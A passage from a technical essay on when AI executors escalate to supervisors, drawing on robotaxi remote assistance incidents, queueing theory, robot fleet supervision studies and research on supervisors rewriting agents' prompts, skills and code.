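While an executor waits for a response, it can continue, stop or move to a safer state. Waymo's cars keep driving and usually resolve the problem without help. According to the company's letter to the senator, they may ask for help even when the software could confidently proceed. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before asking. Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds.

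Waymo's approach differs from Shaikh's model, in which escalation ends the executor's attempt. An executor that can keep gathering evidence while it waits has reason to ask early, so an answer is ready if it needs one. It should withdraw the request once it has settled the question, because an unnecessary request can still take up a helper's time. The number of requests is then a poor measure of how often the executor needs help. None of the seven companies told the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't check either figure.

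*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists the communication delays that companies disclosed. Those that reported a typical delay mostly gave one-way figures between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The worst cases listed include 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. It argues that companies are in effect choosing their own safety limits.

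The companies reply that advice is less sensitive to delay than remote driving, because the vehicle handles steering, braking and collision avoidance. The distinction is reasonable, but transmission is only part of the delay. Waymo says an answer takes seconds, including the time the human needs to look and respond. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 5 metres in 300 milliseconds and 47 metres in three seconds. Even with a fast connection, an executor therefore has to check that an answer still applies when it arrives.

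A software agent needs the same precaution. While it waits for an answer, it can safely read files or collect documents, but it should hold back any email or payment that depends on the answer. It also needs a time limit and a safe action to take if no answer arrives by then. For example, a refund executor could hold the claim for an employee, at the $3 cost used earlier.

### When an executor may refuse advice

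All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that had newer information than the human and delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it.

Escalation can also fail when the executor doubts its own judgement and the supervisor answers wrongly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

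The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It asks why the car followed the advice, whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so distance from an overseas centre can't be the explanation. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation. The car had already stopped for the bus and four other vehicles had passed, so an image a fraction of a second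 old would probably still have shown the signals.

The software may also have contributed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA published before the incident, describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and moved off too soon. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now examining whether Waymo's software update fixed this. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

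The right to refuse advice offers little protection when the executor is unsure of its own answer. Suppose a refund executor has a 60% chance of being right about a claim and consults a supervisor with a 97% chance. If the executor overrules the supervisor whenever they disagree, the final decision is still right only 60% of the time, and the retailer has paid for a review that changed nothing. The executor should refuse only when it has information the supervisor lacked, such as that a cyclist has just appeared, or when the advice breaks a fixed rule, such as by approving a refund larger than the price paid.

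In other cases, the operator has to protect against a wrong answer before it reaches the executor. The wrong "no" about the school bus sent an empty car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept the car waiting a little longer. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for an answer that releases a stopped car than for one that keeps it waiting, for example by asking a second agent to confirm every "no". This would help less if both agents saw the same unclear image. The car could also show the agent what made it suspect a school bus, so that the agent would have to explain why that evidence was misleading instead of answering one short question.

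### Returning control

A supervisor that has taken control must decide when to give it back. If the executor regains control as soon as its estimate rises above the escalation threshold, small changes in the estimate can send the work back and forth. Each handover costs money, because the model taking over has to read what the other has done.

The costs show how far apart the two thresholds should be. Let m be the extra cost of having the supervisor make the next decision, and let w be the cost of each change of control. With the executor in control, escalating is cheaper when

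p < q − m/L − w/L.

With the supervisor in control, returning the work is cheaper when

p > q − m/L + w/L.

The return threshold is therefore higher than the escalation threshold by 2w/L. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching a boiler on and off every few seconds. In the refund fleet, with m at 40 cents and w at 20 cents, an executor should escalate below 94% and regain control above 96%. Control then stays where it is if the executor's estimate moves between 94.5% and 95.5% during a long exchange with a customer, whereas a single threshold of 95% would transfer control at each crossing.

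This calculation covers only one decision. If whoever takes control will keep it for ten decisions, the cost of the change is spread over them, and the gap can be narrower. An estimate that often jumps by three points for no good reason requires a wider gap or averaging over several steps. But too wide a gap wastes money, because the supervisor keeps making routine decisions at 40 cents each.

The estimate used to decide whether to return control to the executor must cover the remaining work, not the problem that caused the escalation. For example, once the supervisor has settled a disputed delivery date, only a standard payment may remain, which the executor can handle easily. The executor also needs an account of what the supervisor did and promised, just as the supervisor needed one from the executor.

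AgentCollab's yes-or-no check can't have two thresholds, so Gao and colleagues controlled switching with a step limit. The large model returns control once it has made progress or reached the limit, and each consecutive failed check raises the limit by two steps, up to a maximum. Compared with a fixed limit, this raised accuracy on the DDV2 web questions from 32.5% to 33.9%, a difference of only four questions. The share of steps at which control changed fell from 49.6% to 45.1%, still close to the 50% expected from choosing a model by coin toss at each step.

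## How many executors one supervisor can serve

A threshold calculated from the costs of a single claim relies on the supervisor being free to review it. When a thousand executors are asking for help, the supervisor often won't be free. Robotics researchers met this problem early, when they wanted one person to run several robots.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction effort* is, roughly, the time a person needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can run is the *fan-out*:

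fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten.

A refund executor decides one claim a minute, and each review takes 20 seconds. If the executor escalates 1% of claims, it works for about 100 minutes between requests, so the fan-out is about 300 executors for each review slot, or 1,500 for the supervisor's five slots. At 1.5%, the five slots can serve only about 1,000 executors, which is the size of the fleet. If executors escalated all hard claims, which make up 10% of the total, the five slots could serve about 155.

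These figures are upper limits. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because robots can get in each other's way and a person has to remember what each one was doing. A long neglect time also doesn't prove that a robot is good, since slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting more work done. Overconfident refund executors similarly raise the fan-out without doing better work, because they ask less often.

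*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long a person estimates it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run. The larger the gap between the two times, the further people fell short of the robots' limit. Refund executors decide for themselves when to ask for help, so the corresponding gap is poor calibration.

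### The queue for reviews

The fan-out formula works as if each request arrived just as the supervisor finished the previous one. Real requests bunch together, so some wait even though review slots go unused at other times.

Queueing theory gives the average wait under two assumptions. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and review times follow an *exponential distribution*, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are much longer. Let λ be the number of requests per second, S the average review time and c the number of slots. On average, a = λS slots are busy, and

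mean wait = P × S/(c − a),

where P is the chance that a new request finds every slot busy. The *Erlang C formula*, which comes from the design of telephone exchanges, gives this chance as

P = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

For the refund supervisor, S is 20 seconds and c is 5.

| Escalation rate | Requests an hour | Slots busy on average | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
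|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 600 | 3.3 | 33% | 4 seconds |
| 1.2% | 720 | 4.0 | 55% | 11 seconds |
| 1.4% | 840 | 4.7 | 84% | 50 seconds |
| 1.45% | 870 | 4.8 | 92% | 110 seconds |
| 1.5% | 900 | 5.0 | 100% | grows without limit |

Raising the escalation rate from 1.2% to 1.4% adds a sixth to the number of requests but more than quadruples the wait. A small change in the executors' confidence or in the threshold can therefore lengthen a wait that nobody noticed enough for customers to complain.

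The waits would be about half as long if every review took exactly 20 seconds, and about two and a half times as long if the standard deviation of review times were twice their average. The assumption that requests are independent matters more, because a courier strike or a faulty product can leave many executors uncertain at once. Suppose 300 executors send requests in the same minute. At the usual 600 requests an hour, the supervisor can handle 300 extra reviews an hour, so it takes an hour to clear the backlog. At 840 requests an hour, it can handle 60 extra and takes five hours.

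At the same percentage of capacity, requests wait less in a large pool of slots than in a small one. Reviewing all 6,000 hard claims an hour would keep 33.3 slots busy on average. A pool of 36 slots would run at 93% of capacity, with a mean wait of about 4 seconds. In a pool of five slots running at 93% of capacity, requests wait 50 seconds because a slot is less likely to come free soon. Splitting one large pool into several small ones, each serving its own group of executors, therefore makes requests wait longer.

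### What a request costs the others

Suppose a 50-second delay costs the retailer 40 cents, because some customers give up and telephone instead. At an escalation rate of 1.4%, the cost of escalating then doubles from 40 to 80 cents, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to

0.97 − 0.80/20 = 0.93.

An executor that is 94% likely to be right should escalate when the queue is empty and act when the wait is 50 seconds.

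This calculation includes only the delay to the claim itself, but each request also delays the ones behind it. At an escalation rate of 1%, one extra request adds a total of about 20 seconds to the other requests' waits, which costs 16 cents at the same price per second. At 1.4%, it adds about 14 minutes, which costs about $6.70.

Reviewing a hard claim prevents $3.80 of expected losses. The review costs 40 cents and the claim's own wait costs another 40 cents, so escalating it seems to save $3.00. But at an escalation rate of 1.4%, the delay it adds costs the other claims more than twice that amount. If the retailer counts the delay to every claim, escalating more hard claims stops saving money at about 810 requests an hour. The supervisor's nominal capacity of 900 reviews an hour is therefore too high a budget.

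An executor can't work this out from its own claim, so the operator has to add a congestion charge to g, the cost of escalating, and adjust it as the queue changes. At an escalation rate of 1.4%, the full charge would lower the threshold to about 60%, and the threshold would rise again as requests fell. If the charge follows the queue too closely, all the executors stop escalating when the queue is long and start again together when it empties. Averaging the queue length over several minutes reduces these swings.

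### Ways to shorten the wait

When the supervisor is a model, the simplest way to shorten waits is to start another copy. At 840 requests an hour, a sixth copy cuts the mean wait from 50 seconds to 7. An operator whose provider limits concurrent calls, or whose supervisors are people, has to arrange spare capacity in advance and pay for it even when it is idle.

Ranking the requests moves the waiting to the claims where it does least harm, though it doesn't shorten the average wait. If the supervisor receives 840 requests an hour and always takes the more important half first, those requests wait about 6 seconds and the others about 94. The supervisor should rank requests by the expected saving per second of review, which is (q − p)L divided by the review time. A $200 claim on which an executor is 90% likely to be right then goes before a $20 claim on which it is 60% likely to be right, since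 a review saves $14.00 on the first and $7.40 on the second. Ranking by doubt alone would reverse that order and put the unreadable photograph near the front, even though the supervisor can't read it either.

Batching helps when many requests are similar. If the supervisor can review ten claims about late parcels in 60 seconds, instead of 200 seconds one at a time, its capacity rises from 900 to 3,000 claims an hour. On a quiet day, batching adds delay. At the 1% rate, requests arrive every six seconds, so a batch of ten takes almost a minute to fill, whereas a single request waits only four seconds on average. The supervisor should therefore batch only requests that are already waiting. Costly claims still need separate reviews, because one misreading can spoil all ten decisions in a batch.

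A delay in the supervisor's response matters less when the executor can wait safely. An executor handling a refund claim can set it aside and turn to the next customer, but a delivery robot stopped on a pavement or a car stopped in a junction keeps causing trouble until help comes.

An operator can also reduce requests by fixing what causes them. According to Motional's letter to Senator Markey, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its robotaxis' interactions with remote staff in 2022. After improvements to lane changing and avoidance, the share fell to about 6%. Motional gives no totals, but if all other requests stayed as frequent, total requests would have fallen by about 89%.

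### Tests of who should get help first

Hoque and colleagues compared rules for assigning 10 supervisors to 100 simulated robots. The robots walked on two legs, walked on four, or turned a cube in a mechanical hand. A robot that fell over or dropped its cube stayed idle until a supervisor reset it, which took five time steps. To prevent constant switching, a supervisor who took control of a robot had to stay with it for at least five steps.

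The researchers' own rule sends help first to robots that are stuck, then to those most uncertain about what to do, and then to those most at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period it leaves stuck robots idle, so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating the task to the others. The researchers scored each rule by its *return on human effort*,

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total supervisor time),

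where M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots and the reward counts completed tasks. Their rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the rules they compared it with, which included random assignment and a rule that only reset stuck robots. Some of the gain came from what the robots learned from being helped, so it isn't a measure of better queueing alone.

The order of priority worked less well in the cube task, where the new rule led to more resets than some of the others and its advantage shrank. Hoque and colleagues suspect the task was too hard for the robots, so a robot that had just been reset soon dropped its cube again. Helping the worst-off executor first can waste a supervisor's time if that executor will fail again at once.

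The simulated supervisors were trained programs that moved between robots instantly. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, the new rule still did best, but only by a small margin. People vary in which of several equally good pushes they choose, and robots that had learned from them appeared uncertain when any of those pushes would have worked.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) addressed that false alarm in *IIFL*. They trained two versions of the policy, each able to represent several good actions at once, and treated a robot as uncertain only when the two versions disagreed about which actions were good. On a simulated cube-stacking task with supervisors who worked in different ways, robots completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 under the earlier method. When the researchers kept the new policy but assigned supervisors at random, the robots completed none.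 This result is stronger evidence for the value of good allocation than the 8.8-fold figure. On real robot arms, the return on human effort was 4.5 times as high as under the other methods.

Evidence from fleets of language models is thinner. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (Kar and Kumar, 2025) simulates 4,096 small agents that pass uncertain cases to one larger model. The system limits demand on the larger model by activating easy regions of the grid first and opening harder ones as the agents improve. Kar and Kumar report that the agents came to rely less on the larger model, but the task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve.

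### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion.

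In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, Waymo said that cars that ask for this confirmation wait until staff handle the request. Staff usually answer promptly, but during the blackout every slow answer left a car stopped at a junction or in a lane of traffic.

Accounts of the scale differ. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company told regulators of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The Voice of San Francisco later reported 1,593 stoppages, a number a city official took from Waymo's own data. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. If Waymo's filing is correct, only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA's figure can't be a count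 of cars. It almost certainly counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

The consequences were serious by either figure. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews removed at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline, which should have helped clear the stalled cars, was overloaded at the same time as the staff who answered the cars.

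Waymo paused its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

### How many staff Waymo has

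Waymo said on 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week, so staff had at most 106 seconds per trip on average, including time spent checking whether a car was occupied or clean. About half the staff work in the Philippines, but the team that handles collisions and other complex events works only in the United States, and agents can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. The number of staff who can deal with a particular problem may therefore be much smaller than 70.

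If 70 people each spent 30 seconds on a request, they could answer 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark traffic signals Waymo says its cars crossed all day. Waymo hasn't said how many staff were on duty in December or how many requests they received, so the estimate isn't conclusive. But it suggests that the backlog had causes besides the number of staff, such as a sudden burst of requests, too few people with the right certification, or answers that took much longer than usual.

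Within days of the blackout, Smith suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He had seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests, and he warned that these can make delays grow far beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering the first request in the queue doesn't help if that car can't move until another one does. The refund fleet's queue formula leaves out such compounding delays because an unanswered claim doesn't lengthen the review of the next one.

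Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human answers, according to Waymo's letter to the senator. That share is a poor guide to how many staff the company needs on a bad day, because cars at dark traffic signals had to wait for a person to answer. A planner would want to know how many such requests could arrive in the worst hour.

Outsiders can't make that calculation because Waymo keeps its detailed staff-to-car ratios confidential, and May Mobility and Tesla also declined to share internal figures. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many staff the company has relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity. They did say it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

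### Lowering the threshold under load

After the blackout, Waymo announced updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts and let them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said it was now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

This could mean that the cars are right more often, because information about a district-wide power outage gives them better grounds for treating a dark signal as a four-way stop. It could also mean that they only ask less often, with a lower chance of being right. Waymo's account doesn't separate the two explanations, and it gives no error rate for the 7,000 crossings.

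One objection to accepting a lower chance of success under load is that executors will take more risks just when conditions are unusual and their confidence is least reliable. Suppose a courier strike begins, and executors that report 94% confidence on the affected claims are right only 80% of the time. With a 50-second queue and a threshold of 0.93, they act, at an expected cost of $4.00 a claim. Escalating would have cost $1.40, so the objection is correct for these claims.

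But keeping the threshold at 0.95 doesn't solve the problem if the strike also raises requests to 1,800 an hour, because most claims won't be reviewed in time for the review to be useful. The supervisor can answer 900 an hour, so the backlog grows by 900 an hour. After about six minutes, the wait is long enough that escalating costs more than acting, even on claims where executors are right only 80% of the time. A claim that arrives after an hour has to wait another hour, which costs $28.80 at the same price per second, more than the $20 cost of an error.

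Holding a claim for an employee costs $3, which is less than acting on it costs in these conditions. The executors can't detect this, because their estimated chance of being right is still 94%. The operator can, because a sudden doubling or tripling of requests is evidence that conditions have changed. When that happens, executors should hold the doubtful claims that the supervisor can't take, and act on them only after someone has checked the executors' accuracy on the new kind of case. Executors should never make a decision that can't be undone because the queue is long.

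This works only as long as holding causes little disruption. A held claim causes no trouble for other claims, but a car that stops at a junction blocks the cars behind it. Each further stop causes more disruption as the junction fills, so the car needs a better place to wait. Smith argues that the classification of an automated driving system should depend partly on whether the vehicle keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while waiting for help, or instead pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

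The operator can also run fewer executors. Zoox's letter to the senator says the company monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. If the refund executors each send 1.8 requests an hour, running 450 of them instead of 1,000 reduces the total to 810 requests an hour. The remaining claims wait, which costs money, but the retailer has chosen the delay and can explain it to customers. Koopman goes further and advises suspending the whole service early, which works best before the first cars get stuck.

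### Sparing the supervisor with a shared record

Some questions that executors send a supervisor don't require its judgement, such as which task to do next, whether another executor has already finished a piece of work, or what the supervisor decided in a similar case. Executors can look up these answers in a shared database without using any of the supervisor's time.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, asked a team of 1,000 agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They instructed one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. They told these helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. The agents shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The team completed the proof in 28.7 hours without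 a researcher directing it.

If each helper had asked the lead one question an hour, and each answer had taken 20 seconds, the lead would have needed about five and a half hours to answer each hour's questions. With the database, a helper could claim a task and read what others had done without messaging the lead. The designers chose a kind of database that can handle a thousand agents writing at the same time, so that two helpers wouldn't both take the same task.

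A shared record also addressed an earlier failure. When Anthropic first tried to produce such a proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A platform built for mathematics solved the problem in that project, and the general-purpose database replaced that platform in the new run. The lead also didn't have to judge the helpers' proofs, because the proof-checking language Lean verified every step and an automatic grader checked their submissions.

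Hardware can be a bottleneck as well as the lead. When the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the larger run, each agent had its own virtual machine. An operator who calculates the number of executors from the supervisor's time alone can miss a hardware limit.

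The helpers ran the same model as the lead, so the run is evidence about coordination, not about escalation to a stronger model. Proofs also divide unusually well into parts that a computer can check. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tools similarly distinguishes *agent teams*, whose members share a task list, claim work and write to one another directly, from *subagents*, which report back to a main agent. Teams use many more tokens than a single session and suit work that members can do independently. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents for sequential tasks or edits to the same file.

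Refund claims are mostly independent, so a shared record of rulings would suit them. The supervisor could store each ruling with its reasons, and an executor with a doubtful claim would look for a matching case before joining the queue. If stored rulings settled 30% of the 840 requests an hour, the supervisor would receive 588, and the mean wait would fall from 50 seconds to less than 4. A wrong ruling would reach every executor that looked it up, so the retailer should record who approved each ruling and expire it when the refund rules change.

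## When the supervisor rewrites the executors' policies

A shared record of rulings helps only when an executor finds a matching case. The supervisor can instead rewrite the policy that all the executors run, so that they can settle similar cases themselves. Each escalation points to a gap in that policy. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Deferral to Learning* that an ordinary cascade never closes these gaps, so it calls the strong model again whenever a similar question arrives.

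Suppose the refund supervisor reviews 200 claims an hour about parcels left with a neighbour, and escalating each one costs $1.00 on average. If the supervisor rewrites the executors' policies so that they get 98% of these claims right, leaving a claim with an executor costs 40 cents on average. The retailer then saves $120 an hour, and the supervisor can review 200 other claims in that time. But the rewrite may also affect the fleet's other decisions. One extra error in every 10,000 of those would cost $120 an hour and cancel the saving.

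### Retraining on the supervisor's corrections

The simplest way to train a robot from an expert is to record the expert doing the task and train on the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can fail on long tasks. One mistake can take the robot into situations the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow. A robot that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can therefore make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, it could be wrong at every step, whereas it would average one mistake if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

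Their algorithm, DAgger, starts from the expert's recordings. It then lets the robot act, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation the robot reaches. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the robot and repeats. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space, with about 1,000 new examples per round. Training only on more of a person's laps didn't improve the driving, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

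Labeling every situation takes an expert as much work as reviewing every decision, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) has the robot ask for help only in novel or risky situations. It measures novelty by how much several versions of the policy disagree about what to do, and risk by the estimated chance that the robot will fail. The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that only the top 1% of past scores exceed it. After every attempt, the robot retrains on the supervisor's actions.

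In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials. A policy trained only on demonstrations, with a similar amount of human input, succeeded in 24, and one trained with a human deciding when to step in succeeded in 57. Novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%, which was more than the budget suggested. If the thresholds keep tracking the robot's recent scores, the robot will ask for help about as often as before even after it becomes twice as reliable.

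An operator can undo retraining by loading the old weights, but that discards every lesson at once. There is no simple way to remove a single bad lesson from the new weights. The operator would have to delete the faulty corrections from the training data and retrain, which is possible only if each correction is labeled with the review it came from. Some lessons aren't worth teaching. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains the small model only on tokens that either it or the large model predicts correctly, ignoring those too hard for both.

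### Editing prompts, playbooks and skills

A supervisor can also change the executors' prompts. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads records of earlier attempts, including error messages, and proposes a new prompt. The system tries the prompt on a small batch of tasks and keeps it only if it beats the prompt it came from. It then chooses among the surviving prompts by their scores on a larger validation set. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also records which prompt each new one came from, so an operator can go back to an earlier version.

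Rewriting a long prompt from scratch can lose the information it has accumulated. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model compressed 18,282 tokens of notes into 122 in a single step. Accuracy on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved with no notes. The paper's system, ACE, keeps a *playbook* of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed, so an editor can change or delete one entry without touching the rest. ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%. However, when it updated the playbook during a financial labelling test without access to correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. According to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), the released code only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively, so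 an operator would have to build the pruning step.

ACE's main tests used one model in every role. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model edit *skills* for weaker ones. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. GPT-5.4 and a weaker model attempted the same 20 tasks with the same skill. GPT-5.4 then compared the two records to find steps the weaker model had skipped or done badly, and edited the skill to spell them out. The weaker model tried again, for up to six rounds, and the researchers chose the version that did best on 30 other tasks.

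On 200 further spreadsheet tasks, GPT-4.1-mini passed 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the edited one. On 70 questions about old Treasury documents, it answered only one more correctly with the edited skill than with no skill. Lan and colleagues conclude that this kind of editing helps when a model skips steps, but seldom when it lacks the ability to carry them out. Instructions that suit the supervisor can also make an executor perform worse. In six of eight tests, weaker models did worse with the original skill than with none.

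Writing more instructions won't help an executor that doesn't follow the ones it has. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 86% of the runs where weak models failed even with a skill, they broke a requirement that the skill already stated.

An editor may also misdiagnose the failure. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) gave a small model a playbook with a deliberately bad rule, to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the test required "5". A second copy of the model then diagnosed 12 such failures and revised the playbook for each. In six cases it wrongly concluded that the first copy had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

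The same study found that editing a sound playbook usually did harm. Shown one failure and its correct answer, the editor produced 27 working revisions of a three-line playbook. Accuracy fell by an average of 19 points, and only four revisions improved it. More than half of the newly broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, and most revisions had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. In a second experiment, the editor could not change that line, and the average loss was at most one point. The experiments differed in other ways too, but preventing the editor from changing format rules has little downside. A stronger editor might do better than this one, which had only 4 billion parameters.

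Newer systems restrict the editor in similar ways. *SkillOpt* (2026) caps the number of edits per step and records rejected ones so the editor can avoid repeating them. *SkillClaw* (2026) has the editor consider whether a failure came from the skill, the agent or the environment, and make no edit when in doubt. In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the editor has five options, including leaving the skill unchanged.

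### Changing code and rules

The supervisor can also edit the code around an executor, such as its tools, its fixed checks and the program that decides what it does next. The study by He analyses public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code and versions survive based on their test results on software tasks. In its main run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Across 145 edits from six runs, an edit was no more likely to repair the failure that had prompted it than to repair the agent's other failures.

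The best agent in the main run still scored 50%. In a run where every working edit replaced the previous version, whether or not it was better, the best score in 80 attempts was 23%, up from 20%. Simulations in the same study show that selection alone could explain both results, even if the average edit had no effect. An operator who installs each rewrite as it arrives should therefore expect much less improvement than one who tests many and keeps the best.

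*Harness-R1* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter editor on whether its changes raise the target agent's success, and the system keeps only changes that help on a rerun. The editor scored 53.6%, compared with 48.8% for GLM-5.2, a much larger model that the researchers prompted but did not train for the task. One patch from a large general-purpose model was based on a plausible diagnosis and ran without errors, but made the agent less successful.

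Version control records which lines of code changed, so an operator can reverse an edit exactly unless later edits depend on it. A threshold is even easier to restore because it is a single number. But restoring the old number doesn't recover the reviews that executors skipped in the meantime, and those reviews might have shown that the new number was too low.

### Why the old threshold stops fitting

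A rewrite changes both the executors' accuracy and their confidence, possibly by different amounts. If confidence rises more than accuracy, executors keep claims that they should escalate. If accuracy rises more, they waste money on unnecessary escalations. For example, executors that report 94% confidence on claims they get right 99% of the time will escalate a claim for $1.00 when keeping it would cost 20 cents on average.

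The right threshold can also move, because a rewrite changes which claims reach the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor's 97% accuracy averages 99% on half of the escalated claims and 95% on the other half. If executors learn to handle the first half, the supervisor is right on only 95% of the remaining claims, and their threshold falls from 95% to 93%. A rewrite can also improve the supervisor if it follows the same instructions as the executors. The skills that Lan and colleagues adapted for weaker models raised GPT-5.4's own pass rate on spreadsheets from 67.5% to at least 76.5%.

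A more serious problem is that the supervisor corrects only the cases executors escalate. DAgger's expert labels every situation, so it also corrects mistakes the robot makes with high confidence. With an escalation threshold, those mistakes never reach the supervisor or enter the training data. More rounds of rewriting can therefore improve executors on claims where their confidence was already low without correcting their high-confidence errors.

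*Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding et al., 2024) describes a system that retrains both the small models and the escalation rule on a large model's answers. The rule learns only from cases sent to the large model. To speed up learning, the system also sends some randomly chosen cases straight to the large model, which exposes confident errors as a side effect. But theoddss of a random escalation fall over time, so the system makes fewer of these checks just as the small models handle more cases.

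Random checks of kept decisions are an expensive source of corrections. If executors would have decided a fifth of escalated claims wrongly, the supervisor finds one error in every five reviews of those claims, at a cost of $2. If 0.5% of kept decisions are wrong, finding one error takes 200 reviews and costs $80. That is still worth paying if the correction prevents more than four similar errors, which cost $20 each. The retailer should therefore add the errors found in its audits of kept decisions to the material the supervisor uses for rewrites.

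### Two readings of a falling escalation rate

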